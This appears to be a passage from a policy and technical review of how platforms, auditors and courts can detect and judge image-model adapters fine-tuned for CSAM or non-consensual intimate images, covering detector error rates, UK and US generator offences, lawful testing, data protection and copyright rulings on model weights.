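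Reviewers can't lawfully generate images to check whether a flag is right, so adding more of them wouldn't solve the problem. They can read the description and training record, look at the uploader's other models and refer the case, but few organisations can take such referrals. According to Kale and colleagues, reporting hotlines are allowed to hold CSAM but can't directly test what a model generates, while police can run such tests but may lack the money or expertise. At a 4.21% false positive rate, a platform that referred every flag would send 42 harmless adapters for each harmful one. Amazon's reports to NCMEC show that large numbers of unreviewed matches can be of little use.

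If 2% of flags are correct, a flag justifies further testing but not removing the model or accusing its uploader. If 50% are correct, a platform could reasonably hold a flagged upload while someone investigates, but it still shouldn't treat the flag as proof, regardless of its legal reporting duties.

The same test would be far more useful against a common problem. If 10% of 100,000 uploads broke a platform's rules on real people, a test that caught them all with a 1% false positive rate would flag 10,000 uploads correctly and 900 wrongly, so 92% of its flags would be correct. The Civitai figures suggest that models of real people are common enough for a 10% rate to be realistic, at least on a platform that prohibits such models without the person's consent.

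For rarer material, a second test can remove many false alarms. The first test, with a 4.21% false positive rate, produces 4,206 false alarms. If the second test has a 1% false positive rate and the two tests' mistakes are independent, about 42 of those false alarms remain. If both tests also catch all 100 harmful adapters, 70% of the remaining flags are correct. But tests often make mistakes on the same adapters. If the second test wrongly flags 20% of the first test's false alarms, 841 remain and 11% of flags are correct.

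Requiring both tests to agree also lowers recall. If two tests each catch 90% of harmful adapters and their misses are independent, both would flag about 81%. Gaussian probing and u₁ are an obvious pair to try, but nobody has published how much their mistakes overlap on CSAM adapters.

Descriptions and account histories can help a platform decide which flags to pursue first. Suppose 1,000 uploads come from accounts that have already had a model removed, and 50 of these uploads are harmful. A test that caught all 50 and had a 4.21% false positive rate would also flag about 40 harmless uploads, so more than half of its flags would be correct. Reviewing accounts rather than individual files could also save time. The 34,439 "Celebrity" models came from 2,804 accounts, one of which had uploaded 975. A clean history shouldn't exempt an upload from testing, though, because new accounts have no record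 of removals.

Before relying on any such combination, a platform should measure false alarms on its own uploads. It can put an upper limit on the false positive rate without labelling them all. If a test flags 2,000 of 100,000 uploads, the rate can't be much above 2%, because every false alarm is among those 2,000. Using a labelled set to show that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 harmless adapters with no false alarms.

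## What the law requires an auditor to prove

A platform can reasonably retest an upload even when the flag that prompted the retest is probably wrong, but a criminal court has to be sure before it convicts. A prosecutor may have to prove what someone adapted a model to do, while a data protection authority asks whether anyone could extract personal data from it, whatever its developer intended.

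### Models adapted to produce CSAM

Section 72 of the UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence in England and Wales to make or adapt a "thing" for creating CSAM or facilitating its creation. Possessing, supplying or offering to supply such a thing is also an offence. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. A "thing" includes a program, a service and information in electronic form. That seems broad enough to cover a LoRA adapter, even though an adapter does nothing until someone loads it with a base model.

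Mai and colleagues read the offence as depending on the maker's intent, not the model's capabilities. If the defendant possesses a model that someone else adapted, the prosecutor has to prove what that person adapted it for, and the defendant's own plans matter less. Evidence of harmful specialisation is useful whether or not the defendant adapted the model, because it shows that someone fine-tuned it on the harmful category.

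The offence doesn't cover a general-purpose model merely because it can produce CSAM. The government writes in its factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* that the offence targets offenders who optimise models to produce CSAM and will not criminalise AI developers. So it probably wouldn't cover the six generators that produced apparent minors by accident in Göller and Steinebach's study.

An auditor can't always tell from a model's weights what it was made for. The government gives training on the likeness of a specific child as one example of how offenders optimise models. A parent might train an adapter on ordinary photographs of a child to make family portraits, and an offender might train one on the same photographs to combine with an explicit adapter. The two files could be almost identical, but only the offender's would be made to facilitate the creation of CSAM. To tell them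 apart, police would need messages, prompts or other files from the device.

The technical evidence could be stronger for children who are already known victims. The factsheet describes a webpage the IWF found that linked to models featuring the likenesses of 128 named victims of child sexual abuse. An organisation that lawfully holds images of these victims could compare a suspect adapter's denoising error on those images with the base model's.

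A defendant charged with possession or supply has a defence if they prove that they didn't know what the thing was and had no cause to suspect it. Hidden triggers could matter here, because a person who downloaded an adapter for another purpose has a much better defence if it behaves normally until someone types a rare word than if it produces abuse images from neutral prompts.

A hosting platform isn't guilty of storing a user's model if it didn't know what the model was and removed it promptly on finding out. Suspicion alone isn't enough to lose this exemption. If only 2% of a detector's flags are correct, a flag hardly counts as knowledge, though a match with a confirmed harmful model probably would. A platform that ignored its flags might still breach its separate duties under the Online Safety Act 2023. Mai and colleagues explain that the Act requires proportionate measures to keep users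 from encountering CSAM and NCII.

The offence also covers "prohibited images" of children, which the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) says include cartoons, manga and drawings. The Scottish version covers only photographs and images that look like photographs. A detector trained solely on adapters for photorealistic CSAM might miss some of what the English offence covers.

Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* may not be in force yet. Under section 255, provisions start by default on dates that ministers set, and the official text still marked section 72 as not in force in August 2026. A prosecutor would have to check whether it has since started and show that the defendant acted after the start date. Someone who made an adapter before then would not be guilty of making it, but could be guilty of possession if they still had it once the offence began.

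### Intimate-image generators and the reasonable person

Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June 2026, criminalises making, adapting, supplying or offering to supply a tool for creating fake intimate images. The maximum sentence is three years. Possession alone is not an offence under this section, so police who find an adapter built for this purpose on a suspect's drive need evidence that the suspect made or supplied it, such as a training record or an upload history.

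The prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant made or supplied the thing, and then that a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would conclude that the defendant made or supplied it for use as an intimate-image generator. It doesn't have to prove what the defendant was thinking. The Home Office and Ministry of Justice call this strict liability in a human-rights memorandum on the *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026).

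Suppose an uploader shares an adapter of an actress alongside a gallery of ordinary portraits. PAIA, which compares denoising errors on pictures of a subject, could show that the adapter has learned her likeness, but that alone wouldn't make it an intimate-image generator. If the uploader also shared an explicit adapter and told people to load the two together, a reasonable person might conclude otherwise, even though PAIA's result would be the same.

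A defendant can also avoid conviction by proving that they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent people from using the thing to make such images without consent. The section doesn't list these steps. A developer might point to filtered training data or a prompt audit with no harmful results, but an audit of a few hundred images from plain prompts would be weak evidence. For an open-weight model, a court might also ask whether the developer tested how easily fine-tuning would undo the protection.

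The Home Office published non-statutory guidance for police on these offences, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators*, in October 2026.

### Sole intent, design and function in US states

US federal law bans creating and distributing synthetic CSAM but not the tools for making it. The ban on images is also limited, because the Supreme Court held in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) that purely synthetic images are protected speech unless they are obscene or depict an identifiable real child. Obscenity depends partly on community standards and on whether a work has serious artistic, literary, political or scientific value, so an image classifier cannot determine whether an image is obscene.

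Some states have gone further and passed laws on tools. Mai and colleagues compare three of them:

- In Texas, the Responsible AI Governance Act 2025 bans people from building or sharing an AI system if their *sole intent* is to produce CSAM.
- Tennessee's HB 0769 makes it a crime to knowingly possess, distribute or produce a tool *designed* to create CSAM.
- Minnesota's HF 1606 concerns what a service *does*. The owner of a website or app may not let users "nudify" a picture of an identifiable person, do it for them or advertise such a service.

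Suppose an adapter was trained on 300 abuse images and 700 lawful images of adults. In Tennessee, a jury could find that its maker designed it to produce CSAM even though it has other uses. In Texas, the maker could argue that producing CSAM was not the sole aim. An accurate estimate of the training mixture wouldn't settle that argument, because the maker might have included the lawful images only to preserve the model's other abilities.

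An auditor can test for Minnesota's prohibited function more directly, by submitting a photograph of a consenting adult and seeing what the service returns. The auditor doesn't need to compare the service with a base model or infer what its owner wanted. But the law exempts services that require the user to apply substantial technical or artistic skill. A one-click app clearly doesn't qualify for this exemption, but a platform that hosts adapters might, since its users have to download a file, load it with a base model and work out how to prompt it. An image test can hardly measure how much skill this takes.

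The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 gives victims a quicker remedy. Platforms must remove nonconsensual intimate imagery (NCII) within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. This should help when a model's gallery contains intimate pictures of someone, but it's much less clear that the duty extends to the model file.

### Who may lawfully run the tests

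Kale and colleagues set out who may handle CSAM, mainly from a US perspective.

| | May hold it | May train a model on it | May generate it to test a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| General public | No | No | No |
| AI developers and platforms | No, with narrow exceptions | No, with narrow exceptions | No |
| Reporting hotlines, such as NCMEC | Yes | Yes | No |
| Police | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Developers and platforms can get hashes of known images. In some cases they may also extract embeddings from CSAM found on their own services and use them to train a detector. These embeddings help find more images, but they don't provide the labelled harmful adapters that a method such as Gaussian probing needs. For direct access to the material, a company has to work with a hotline or the police.

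This division of powers makes results hard to check, because a hotline that trains a detector needs the police to confirm its flags. A defendant's expert also needs access to the suspect model, and preferably to the detector's training examples, because the expert could not otherwise check the error rates. In England and Wales, section 72 includes a defence for acts done for criminal proceedings or to prevent, detect or investigate crime, but the person relying on it has to prove it.

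An auditor who tests a suspect adapter for NCII by generating an intimate picture of the person it depicts may now also commit an offence, unless that person consents or a defence applies. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* brought the offence of creating a "purported intimate image" of an adult into force on 6 February 2026.

Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* could make lawful testing easier. It lets ministers create defences for people they authorise to investigate whether a technology was "made or adapted" to create illegal material, or to test whether it could. Ministers can attach conditions, charge fees and withdraw an authorisation.

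The section has been in force since 29 June 2026, but it only gives ministers the power to make regulations. Mai and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that the testing defence was not yet operational.

The defence will also not cover making or supplying an intimate-image generator, the offence in section 99, unless ministers change the list of offences it can cover. The list does include making and possessing indecent images of children, the CSAM generator offence in section 72, and creating or sharing intimate images of adults. A laboratory that trained intimate-image adapters to evaluate a detector would have to rely on section 99's own defences, one of which covers preventing or detecting crime.

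The United States has no comparable exemption. British authorisation wouldn't protect an American partner, so a joint project might have to keep all its testing in the UK. The British scheme could still finally allow someone to check stand-in experiments against real material.

### Could the weights themselves count as illegal images?

If a model's weights legally counted as the images it was trained on, possessing the model could be the same as possessing the images, and a prosecutor wouldn't need a special offence for generators. Mai and colleagues point out that US Justice Department guidance treats data that "can be converted into a visual image" as CSAM, and that Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, uses a similar definition. These definitions stop offenders from avoiding the law by storing images in another format.

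Weights qualify only if someone can recover a particular image from them. A positive membership test wouldn't prove this, because a model can be trained on an image without being able to reproduce it. A classifier that identifies an adapter's subject wouldn't prove it either. The prosecutor would need a near copy of a known abuse image, extracted from the weights. Few people could lawfully attempt that extraction, because it would itself create CSAM.

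Even successful extraction might not be sufficient proof. According to Mai and colleagues, policy work on privacy and copyright suggests that recovery should count only if it is easy, and nobody has decided how easy it must be. The best published method for adapters needed the training captions and recovered between 1% and 4% of training images in strict matches, so a court could reasonably hesitate to call that conversion.

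The British government doesn't appear to think that existing image offences cover fine-tuned models. In its factsheet, it justifies the new offence partly on the grounds that these models were "not currently illegal". That view doesn't bind a court, and prosecutors using the existing offences would have a much stronger case against a small adapter that reliably reproduced a known abuse image than against a general-purpose model.

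### Personal data inside a model

Data protection law puts more of the burden on the developer. Under the EDPB's Opinion 28/2024, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the likelihood of getting that data out is insignificant. Authorities must consider all the means the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to obtain it.

The EDPB names several attacks that a developer's tests might cover:

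- membership inference, and attribute inference, which deduces a fact about someone in the training data;
- regurgitation and exfiltration, in which a model repeats its training data or someone takes the data out;
- model inversion and reconstruction, which work back from a model to the data behind it.

Passing these tests is evidence only that the model resists the attacks the developer tried. For large diffusion models, passing a membership test may be weak evidence, because most such tests do little better than chance at telling whether an image was in the training data. An authority should therefore ask whether the developer's test would have detected a problem. One way to check is to plant marked images before training and see whether the test finds them.

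The EDPB gives no number for "insignificant", and an authority that looked only at the average likelihood of extraction would miss the people for whom it is high. In the best-known extraction experiment on Stable Diffusion, very few captions produced a training image, but most of the recovered images showed a recognisable person. Anyone who had the caption for one of those images and generated a few hundred images from it was very likely to get a near copy.

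The authority can find that the developer breached its duty to demonstrate compliance if the developer's documents don't show that it took effective measures to make the model anonymous. The authority doesn't have to extract anything from the model itself, so an outside auditor's inconclusive test is less of an obstacle than it would be in a prosecution.

Models built to imitate a particular person are a simpler case. The EDPB says that a model fine-tuned on someone's voice recordings to mimic their voice, for example, can't count as anonymous. An adapter trained on photographs of a real person to depict them seems very similar. The auditor would need to show that the adapter had learned that person's likeness, not that it had memorised any one photograph.

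Other regulators have taken different positions. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that large language models don't store personal data, because they contain mathematical relationships between fragments of words. In December 2024, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) wrote that some generative models hold training data in a retrievable form, so distributing an open model could mean distributing personal information. The ICO's view fits the evidence on diffusion models better, although Hamburg's authority was writing only about language models.

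The CNIL, the French data protection authority, followed with guidance in July 2025. It expects developers to analyse a model's status and document the result, including attack tests where needed. It also accepts that strong safeguards around a model, such as restricted access and output filters, can prevent people from extracting data the model contains. That might help the provider of a closed service, but not a developer who has published the weights, since anyone can run the model without the safeguards.

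### Two courts on whether weights contain copies

In November 2025, courts in London and Munich reached seemingly opposite conclusions about copyright. GEMA, which manages music rights in Germany, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known songs. The Munich Regional Court found that GPT-4 and GPT-4o had memorised the lyrics, and that their presence in the weights was a reproduction under copyright law even though the models stored the words as numerical values spread across many parameters.

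The court in effect relied on an extraction test. Simple prompts had produced the lyrics largely word for word, and the judges considered the texts too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. This reasoning resembles the argument that a short caption can't supply all the detail in a recovered photograph. The judgment was first-instance and open to appeal.

A week earlier, the High Court in London had ruled in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that Stable Diffusion was not an "infringing copy" of Getty's photographs. The judge accepted that something intangible, such as a model, could be an infringing copy, but only if it contains or has contained a copy. The judge found that Stable Diffusion's weights had never contained one.

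The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the evidence was different. GEMA showed the court its members' lyrics coming out of the models. For this part of its claim, Getty argued that the model was an infringing copy because training it in the UK would have infringed copyright. It didn't rely on the weights storing its photographs. The London ruling therefore doesn't settle what an English court would do with a photograph that an auditor had extracted, and Getty's appeal may not settle it either.

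An auditor in an image case would also face more argument over what counts as a copy. Lyrics can be compared word for word, but an extracted photograph may reproduce the original's layout and still get details wrong, such as the carpet. The auditor should report the similarity measure and its cutoff. They should also report the prompts and the number of attempts, because a single striking match picked from thousands would be easy to attack.

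### Which test bears on which question

| Legal question | Most relevant tests | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Did someone adapt the model for CSAM? (UK section 72, Tennessee) | Gaussian probing, classifiers that use the weights, denoising error on known abuse images | Who did it, and the purpose of an adapter trained on ordinary pictures of a child |
| Was CSAM the sole aim? (Texas) | Estimates of the training mixture, training records | Any other use the maker had in mind |
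| Would a reasonable person see an intimate-image generator? (UK section 99) | PAIA for a person's likeness, with a separate comparison for explicit content | How the uploader presented the model and expected people to use it |
| Does the service undress people in photographs? (Minnesota) | Direct tests with pictures of consenting adults | How much skill the user needs |
| Can anyone get personal data out? (EU data protection law) | Extraction, reconstruction, membership tests | Data that a better attack might recover |
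| Does the model contain a copy of this work? (copyright) | Extraction with controls | Whether the court treats recoverable content as a stored copy |

No single test in the table can establish that a model combines a real person's likeness with sexual content. Running PAIA alongside a second comparison for explicit material doesn't show that the person and the explicit material appeared in the same training images. Mai and colleagues list detecting this combination as an open technical problem.

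NCII laws generally protect identifiable people, but Mai and colleagues find that existing guidance doesn't specify how closely an image must resemble someone or which features count. Tattoos, skin marks and knuckle creases can identify someone in a real photograph, but it isn't known whether they are reliable in generated images. People and software also disagree about when two faces belong to the same person.

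Victims are increasingly private individuals. Mai and colleagues cite a study of nudification on the forum 4chan in which 55.8% of the targets were not celebrities, compared with 4.7% in earlier work. A platform can collect reference photographs of film stars and check new uploads against them, but it can't run this check for a private individual until the victim comes forward with pictures.

Section 72 may apply to a component on a device even if it produces illegal images only in combination with other components, because the words "facilitating the creation" cover a component that can't produce CSAM by itself. The prosecutor must still show that someone made or adapted the component for that use, which would be very hard for an ordinary image-editing model. Researchers don't yet have a good way to measure how much each component contributes.

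Other traces can help show what a suspect did. Some models watermark their images, and a watermark from a model on the same device would suggest that the suspect generated the images there and didn't just download them. Settings recorded in an adapter file might link it to a particular guide or community, though Mai and colleagues consider it an open question how reliable such links are.

### Inferring intent from a model

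Mai and colleagues suggest that two measurements, propensity and uplift, might support an inference about intent. An auditor can estimate propensity by prompting the model. Uplift is how much easier it is to produce harmful material with the model than with existing tools.

If fine-tuning raises the share of attempts that produce some prohibited content from 1% to 20%, the number of attempts needed for a 95% chance of producing it at least once falls from 299 to 14. An increase that large would be hard to explain as an accident of training on landscapes. For CSAM, though, only a few authorised people could lawfully make this measurement.

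As of November 2026, Mai and colleagues knew of no prosecutions under the generator laws in England and Wales or the United States. No court has therefore decided how much evidence of specialisation is enough to prove intent. They expect future cases to rely on context, such as how the maker advertised the model, where it circulated, and the prompts and filenames on a seized device.

The hardest case would be a device that held a model and no other evidence. If Gaussian probing labelled the model as CSAM, that would raise the odds that it was made for abuse. But the court would have no sound basis for estimating the odds before the test, so a conviction based on the label alone would be unsafe.
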